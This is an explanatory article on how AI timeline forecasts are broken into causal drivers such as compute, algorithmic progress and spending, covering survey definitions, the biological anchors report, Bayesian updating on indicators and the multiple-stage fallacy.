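# Breaking AI timeline forecasts into causal drivers and observable indicators

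## What it means to forecast AI by its drivers

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It usually gives probabilities for different dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. These estimates come from academic surveys, forecasting platforms, research groups and AI companies, and governments and firms plan around them. Some forecasters work out the date from its causes, such as the growth of computing power, and then pick measurements that would show early on whether those causes are advancing faster or slower than expected.

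Forecasters break AI timelines into drivers because nobody can check a bare date in time. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and after a few hundred such forecasts knows whether it rained about 30% of the time. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 2035 has to wait until 2035, or until it arrives, and by then the plans based on that date have already worked or failed. Under the more demanding definitions, human-level AI has never been achieved, so there are no past arrivals to learn from either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

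Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unfortunate that there were no intermediate predictions. Intermediate predictions are useful because they can fail well before the final date. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems after the survey closed. This revealed the panel's error years before 2030, but it is much harder to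 say how far a miss on one benchmark should move a date for human-level AI.

### How to read a forecast distribution

An invented forecast, for example, puts 10% on 2027, 20% on 2028, 15% on 2029 and 10% on 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030, because the running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030. The 10th percentile is the end of 2027. If the running total reaches 90% in 2045, the 10th to 90th percentile range runs from the end of 2027 to 2045. The forecast then gives an 80% chance that the date falls within that range, a 10% chance that it falls earlier, and a 10% chance that it falls later or never comes.

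The mode comes before the median here because the distribution, like most AI timelines, has a long tail of later dates. The forecast milestone can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog adds a reason specific to AI. Computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed translates into a wider range of dates.

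Mixing up modes and medians has caused public confusion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, explained that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress once AI speeds up AI research) had already slipped to 2028, while 2027 remained his mode. When the group released a new model that winter, several newspapers wrote that he had pushed his date back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles had compared his old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, so the newspapers were right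 about the direction of the change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references a November 2026 update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the year in that title could be either a mode or a median.

A model's output can also differ from what its makers believe. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, gives an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's dates for whatever he thinks it leaves out. In January 2026, his date for full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. His date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought its later stages were too slow.

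Scoring a distribution also takes care. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In November 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. Even if the report holds up, the proof alone does not refute a median near 2050, because the forecast also gave some probability to the first three years, and how badly it did depends on how large that probability was.

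### The target changes the answer

That survey is also the clearest example of a forecast date changing with the definition used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and can stretch far to the right, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The spread of the averaged curve therefore reflects both each researcher's uncertainty and the disagreement among researchers.

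One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Another 774 respondents forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The 69-year gap between the 50% dates is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would seem to have automated every occupation already, or nearly so.

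Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but some may still have read "automation" as actual replacement. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring deployment, though its wording rules that out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, found a similar gap. It put a 50% chance of full automation of labour 122 years away, far beyond its date for machine intelligence. In the latest round, from December 2024, the medians were 2042 for machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labour, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. It reports a 10% response rate and the survey team's warning that staff of leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

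The form of the question affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. Half the respondents in 2023 were asked in what year high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their even-chance date was 17 years away. The other half were asked how probable it was by given years, and their even-chance date was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

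The same label can have different definitions. In Grace's surveys, "HLMI" means AI that can do every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", which must do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey required AI to do most human professions as well as a typical human. "AGI" is defined even more loosely. OpenAI's charter defines it by most economically valuable work, while others define it as matching a well-educated adult across the main domains of cognition, or as pursuing goals without being told how. Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can verify, so their targets are narrower. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

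| Milestone | What it requires | Whose forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| AGI, in the AI Futures Project's sense | AI matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | December 2030 |
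| AGI, in the same sense | As above | Lifland, January 2026 | January 2035 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, late 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, late 2023 | 2116 |

The Automated Coder date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Much of the spread between the top and bottom rows exists because different people were asked in different years, so the table is not a timetable of successive events.

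Some people think AGI has already arrived. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI exists, defined as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The sample is small, but it shows that when the bar is low enough, some researchers no longer consider AGI a future event.

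Forecasters also differ over which stage their dates refer to. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. These stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Because of such lags, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

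### Five terms and a bridge

Suppose a city is building a bridge and wants to estimate when it will open. The drivers are the causes that determine the date, such as how fast crews build the piers, how regularly steel arrives, and whether the money lasts. An indicator is something the city can observe before the opening that should change its estimate, such as the number of piers standing at the end of March. An indicator becomes a trigger when the city decides in advance how it will respond, for example by renewing the ferry contract if fewer than six piers are standing by then.

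A scenario is a coherent account of one way things could go. For a bridge under construction, one scenario is that the winter is mild, the steel arrives on time and the bridge opens in spring. Another is that a flood closes the site, the contractor runs short of cash and work stops for a year. Both scenarios can help the local ferry operator plan, even without probabilities attached.

The engineer who adds up the remaining work, pier by pier, is taking the inside view, which reasons from the particular causes in the case at hand. Her colleague takes the outside view, looking up forty similar bridges, finding that most opened late, and pushing the expected opening date back by the usual overrun. Those forty bridges are the reference class. Forecasters disagree about how broadly each term applies, but the difference is clear enough in this example.

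The engineer's sum is also a decomposition, because it replaces one hard estimate with several easier ones and a rule for combining them. AI forecasters do the same with the drivers of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but they judged all five inputs substantial, and their answers differed widely.

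### Compute, orders of magnitude and Bayes' rule

"Compute" is the field's word for computing resources, and forecasters measure the compute that goes into training a model in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second and runs for 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, nearly four months, performs 10<sup>22</sup>. Ten thousand such chips perform 10<sup>26</sup>. (FLOP counts operations. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed.)

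Numbers this large are easier to follow in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the training compute of leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. A factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so at that pace compute grew by an order of magnitude every 17 to 20 months, or by eight to ten orders of magnitude over the fourteen years.

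Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. It multiplies the effect of hardware. If a company trains with ten times the compute and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, what forecasters call its effective compute grows thirtyfold, or by about one and a half orders of magnitude.

Indicators need a different piece of arithmetic. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Say the mayor starts with a 40% chance that the bridge opens on time. If it is going to open on time, there is a 90% chance that six piers will stand by the end of March; if it is going to be late, the chance is 30%. March ends and six piers are standing. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

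P(on time | six piers) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%

If the crews had missed the target, the same rule would have lowered the probability from 40% to about 9%. The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two conditional probabilities. Here the ratio is 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one, so seeing six piers triples the mayor's odds from two-to-three to two-to-one. If six piers had been equally likely whether the bridge was on time or late, the ratio would have been one and the mayor's odds should not have changed. Likewise, a striking AI result should not change a forecast if fast and slow timelines predict it equally well.

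### What a decomposition is for

Forecasters who split a date into drivers hope first to make it more accurate. Someone with no feel for when machines will outperform people at every task may still have good data on how fast training compute has grown. Errors in the separate estimates can partly cancel, but they can also compound if the forecast omits a driver or combines the estimates wrongly. In Grace's survey, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and think of one likely to be among the last automated before they dated the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues suggest that working through these examples may have pushed the answers later. If it did, splitting the question may have moved the date by decades, and no one can yet tell whether that made it more accurate.

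Decomposition is easier to defend as a way to locate disagreement. Two people with medians of 2030 and 2050 may agree about the growth of compute and differ only on how much of it the milestone needs, and decomposing their forecasts would show them this. *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic study by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), decomposed expectations about the economy in this way. It found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Yet the link between expecting AI to do more of one's own job and expecting higher unemployment was very similar in both groups. This suggests that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. Not every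 dispute can be broken down so neatly. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Finally, a forecast built from drivers gives its users indicators to watch. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners who assume a distant date revise it if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if such systems arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time because any single one may mislead.

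## Compute, algorithms and spending as drivers

The simplest driver model assumes that a milestone arrives once effective compute reaches a required level. The time left is then the gap between that level and the effective compute of today's largest training runs, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude that developers add each year.

Effective compute grows with spending on training, with the computation that a dollar buys and with better algorithms:

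effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add. If spending grows by a factor s each year, FLOP per dollar by h and algorithmic efficiency by a, and the gap is G orders of magnitude, then

years to go = G / (log<sub>10</sub> s + log<sub>10</sub> h + log<sub>10</sub> a)

Suppose, only for illustration, that the gap is six orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold a year, because spending grows 3.6x and hardware improves 1.4x, and algorithms improve threefold, then compute adds 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.48. The gap closes in 6 / 1.18, or about 5.1 years. If investors stop funding increases and spending stays flat, hardware adds only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the total falls to 0.62, and the gap takes about 9.6 years to close.

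The formula treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute required. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought that some new method would probably invalidate any such calculation. He compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that no such method has appeared so far.

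### The biological anchors report

Early forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina, then extended hardware trends to find when an affordable computer would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of trend to predict human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it an even chance by 2028, partly for the same reasons. Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with the speed of a running computer, which leaves out the much larger amount of computation needed to train a model.

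In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on biological anchors that became the standard reference for several years. It estimated when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) described the estimates as "very much in flux". According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compute was a natural choice of driver because it is easy to measure and because many successful algorithms had existed for decades before researchers had the computing power to make them work.

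Cotra first estimated how much compute the model would need with 2020 algorithms. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. The computation that "trained" a brain can be counted in several ways, so she used six different methods.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP required | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
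| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
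| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The neural network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. Each one multiplies the FLOP that a brain-like model performs per "subjective second" by the number of subjective seconds it must train for. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. The length of training depends on the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) and on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might wait years for it.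 Cotra's range for the horizon length runs from an instant to a billion subjective seconds, or about 32 years, and she considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

The other anchors needed just as much judgement. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that roughly 10<sup>21</sup> were alive at any time. She raised the lifetime anchor, partly because the things engineers build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out.

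Next, Cotra forecast what a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. According to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra reasoned that by 2040 a company might spend $100 billion on the compute for a final training run, which implies that spending doubles every two years or slightly longer. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share suggested by the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

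Simple division comes close to Cotra's result. Together these rates raise effective compute by 2.1x to 2.6x a year, or 0.33 to 0.42 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. The cumulative weight in the table passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, near 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, which is twelve orders of magnitude higher. Dividing twelve by those rates gives 29 to 37 years, or a date between 2049 and 2057. Cotra's own model also included a surge in spending before 2025 and ceilings later on, and it used the full distribution of compute requirements. It gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In 2022 she revised her own median to 2040.

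Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later data and finds that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3x a year, where she had expected 1.3x, while spending and hardware prices stayed fairly close to her forecasts. Developers also lengthened their training runs, a factor she had left out. In total, effective compute grew 10.7x a year, against an expected rate that the post puts at 3.6x. Cotra had told readers that, of the model's four main components, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking" about. She started from a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed a slower rate because progress towards a general ability would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Even the study's own rate, a halving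 every 16 months, is only 1.7x a year.

An error in the growth rate moves the forecast date more than an error in the anchor because it applies to every order of magnitude still to be covered. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the middle of her range, misjudging the requirement by one order of magnitude moves the date by 2.6 years. Raising the growth rate to 10.7x a year, or about one order of magnitude, cuts the time needed to cover twelve orders of magnitude from about 32 years to under 12.

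The same sensitivity can push the date later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered questions close to some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model without changing its compute requirements. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve somewhat faster than Cotra did, but they thought the price of computation would take 4.1 years to halve and spending 8.4 years to double. The model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the spending forecast. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly the superforecasters gave 3.75%, though under a definition based on economic growth. They had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimates,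 training costs had already passed that figure in 2023.

### When the drivers cause one another

The illustration above assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year even after spending stops growing. If the spending slowdown also halves the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve by the square root of three, or about 1.7x, each year. Total growth then falls to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and the wait grows from 9.6 years to about 15.6. The formula still works, but a forecaster can no longer estimate its three growth rates separately.

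Compute can drive algorithmic progress because some methods help only in large models and because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Better models in turn earn revenue that pays for more compute. AI systems may also speed up AI research itself, and capturing that feedback loop requires a simulation model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To account for this gain, Gundlach's team took a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute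 needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicted a total saving of 21.7x, but the team measured a combined saving of 7.9x.

The team found much larger gains when it varied model size. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352x gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. A further 3.7x comes from the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which replaced an earlier rule that gave large models too little data. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the 3,360x gain that the team could reconstruct. At a much smaller training scale of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the whole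 period's algorithmic progress may have been worth only 20x, less than the 32x hardware gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network processes each input. These models' algorithmic advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so its growth rate is zero. A forecaster who extends the first trend could record rapid progress for years even if nobody improved on the current method.

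The 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the models of 2023 had many billions. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. The team also ran no experiments on training data, and its analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models. So the paper is stronger evidence that past algorithmic gains needed growing compute than evidence for any particular share.

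Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the need for experiments. They forecast AI's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model the horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves with the compute E that developers use for experiments:

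dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as A rises. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, E + C, the horizon's growth rate is

d log Y/dt = γ (1 + λ/β) × d log(E + C)/dt

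where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Both effects run through compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. This is a stronger dependence than the one in the illustration. If algorithms there slowed in full proportion to compute, the wait would be about 24 years.

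The equation works only if γ stays constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening among the largest models. They consider the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

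The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms, about 3.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 37x).

The team based its projection on OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, which *The Information* reported in September 2025 and which show growth slowing from about 2028. Under this projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date implied by the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability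 are delayed by seven years instead of two.

These delay estimates assume that compute, and never the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the model cannot be used to predict the effect of millions of AI researchers. It also assumes that the horizon grows steadily, whereas according to Astral Codex Ten the trend's slope changed around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the compute used to run models from their series. If that compute produced some of the recent gains, the horizon depends less on research compute than the equation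 implies.

### How uncertain the growth rates are

Forecasters agree fairly well on training compute, which they can estimate from chips and running times. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites Epoch AI's figure of 4.2x growth a year since 2010, along with hardware gains of about 1.35x a year. If FLOP per dollar rose as fast as hardware performance, higher spending and longer training runs together account for the remaining growth of roughly 3.1x a year. Forecasters disagree more about algorithms.

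| Driver | Estimates of yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6x (Astral Codex Ten, from Epoch AI's data); 4.1x (notable models, in Gundlach and colleagues); 4.2x (CeSIA) | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hardware | 1.2x (superforecasters, in Hadshar); 1.35x (CeSIA); 1.4x (Moore's law, in Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Algorithms | 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues); 2.8x (Ho and colleagues); 3.0x (Astral Codex Ten, from Epoch AI's data); 3.5x (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.32 to 0.55 |

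The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2.1x covers only the innovations that Gundlach's team could reconstruct, while the 3.5x includes post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of data. The estimates are also less certain than the range in the table suggests, because the confidence interval around the 3.5x is far wider than the spread of the four figures.

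With one number for each driver, the formula gives a single date, which is misleading even if every number is a fair average. If effective compute is equally likely to grow by 0.4 or 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap is again six orders of magnitude, the average rate of 0.8 gives a wait of 7.5 years. But the actual wait would be either 15 years or 5, for an average of 10, because slow growth adds more years than fast growth removes.

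Errors in the separate factors also add up. Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the required compute, the compute available by some date and the algorithmic gains by then are each uncertain by about one order of magnitude (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is about 1.7 orders of magnitude (the square root of three). If they all push the date the same way, it is three orders of magnitude. At the slow pace of the 15.6-year case, these amount to 4.5 years and almost 8 years of uncertainty. Errors tend to push the same way when the drivers cause one another. For example, a collapse in funding would hold back both training runs and the experiments behind new algorithms.

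A forecaster can address both problems by randomly drawing a gap and a set of linked growth rates, calculating the resulting date, and repeating this thousands of times. Cotra used a full distribution for the compute requirement but single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made her model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

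Distributions still contain a good deal of judgement. A later interactive model by Epoch AI estimates the compute needed to train a model that imitates human reasoning. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound because someone may find a method that needs less compute. To get a central estimate, it shrinks the distribution towards 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on a log scale, so 10<sup>32</sup> becomes 10<sup>30</sup>. This reduction brings the date forward by 1.7 years at the fast pace of the first illustrative case, and by more than five years at the slow pace of the third.

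## Chains of conditions and the effects of splitting a question

The effective-compute formula suits a milestone that arrives once developers have enough computing power and good enough methods. But a milestone may also need cheap robots, a steady supply of chips or a couple of decades without a major war. Some forecasters therefore pick a date, list everything that must go right before it, and multiply the probabilities. This gives a single probability of reaching the milestone by that date instead of a distribution over many dates.

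The arithmetic is the chain rule of probability. For three conditions A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is the chance of one condition given that all the earlier ones have come true. The rule is a theorem and holds for any conditions in any order, so mistakes come from the numbers people put into it. Suppose someone fills a jar with beans of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that ten beans from the jar are all blue is one-third, because once the first bean turns out blue, the rest are certain to be blue. A careless forecaster who multiplies ten factors of one-third gets about 1 in 59,000.

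Conditions for AI are seldom linked that tightly, but they do share causes. A world in which researchers have found the algorithms for human-level AI probably also has better robots and more money for chips, so the later factors should be higher.

### A ten-step case against AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the rule to a chain of ten steps. It uses a definition of transformative AGI taken from Open Philanthropy, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. This definition is harder to meet than those that cover only cognitive tasks, because it includes physical work. The second column of the table gives the paper's estimates. The other two show, for illustration, how the estimates change if the chance of failure at every step is a quarter or a half lower than the paper assumes.

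| Step, given success at all earlier steps | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Failure a quarter less likely | Failure half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 70% | 80% |
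| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 59.5% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

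None of the ten steps looks hopeless by itself. The probabilities of the first five multiply to about 1% and those of the five about derailment to 38%, so the whole chain comes to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3% was unlikely and that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities. The product of the third column is almost 3%, though seven of its ten probabilities are within ten percentage points of theirs. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%. A geometric mean of 79% would give a product of 10%, and one of 93% would give 50%.

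They explained several of the low numbers in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. They gave the algorithms only a 60% chance because twenty years is a short time, easier problems have taken longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident. They doubted that AI would learn physical jobs quickly because it might have to practise in the real world. AlphaZero mastered Go fast because a computer could simulate and score the game, whereas developers of self-driving cars have had to put fleets on the road and pay people to supervise them. If AGI first appears in 2038, developers will also have only about four years to train it for nearly every job. They noted that many people would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone employs them to do so. They took this as evidence that today's robot bodies are not good enough, whatever intelligence controls them.

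The running-cost step has the largest effect on the product, which would be 2.5% without it. This step requires hardware and software together to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that figure partly on estimates of how much the brain computes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the paper's most persistent critic on the forum, read those estimates as one to ten million floating-point operations each time a synapse fires. He objected that copying the human visual cortex at that rate would take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, but Christiano still could not see where their numbers came from.

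### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long before that exchange, Yudkowsky had argued against making this kind of estimate at all, calling the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his main example, an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's numbers implied that Trump had a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

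A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the last two stages. If Trump had already won the first four, he would probably be a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chances in the remaining stages should have been well above 50%. Yudkowsky argued that even people who know they must condition on earlier success adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

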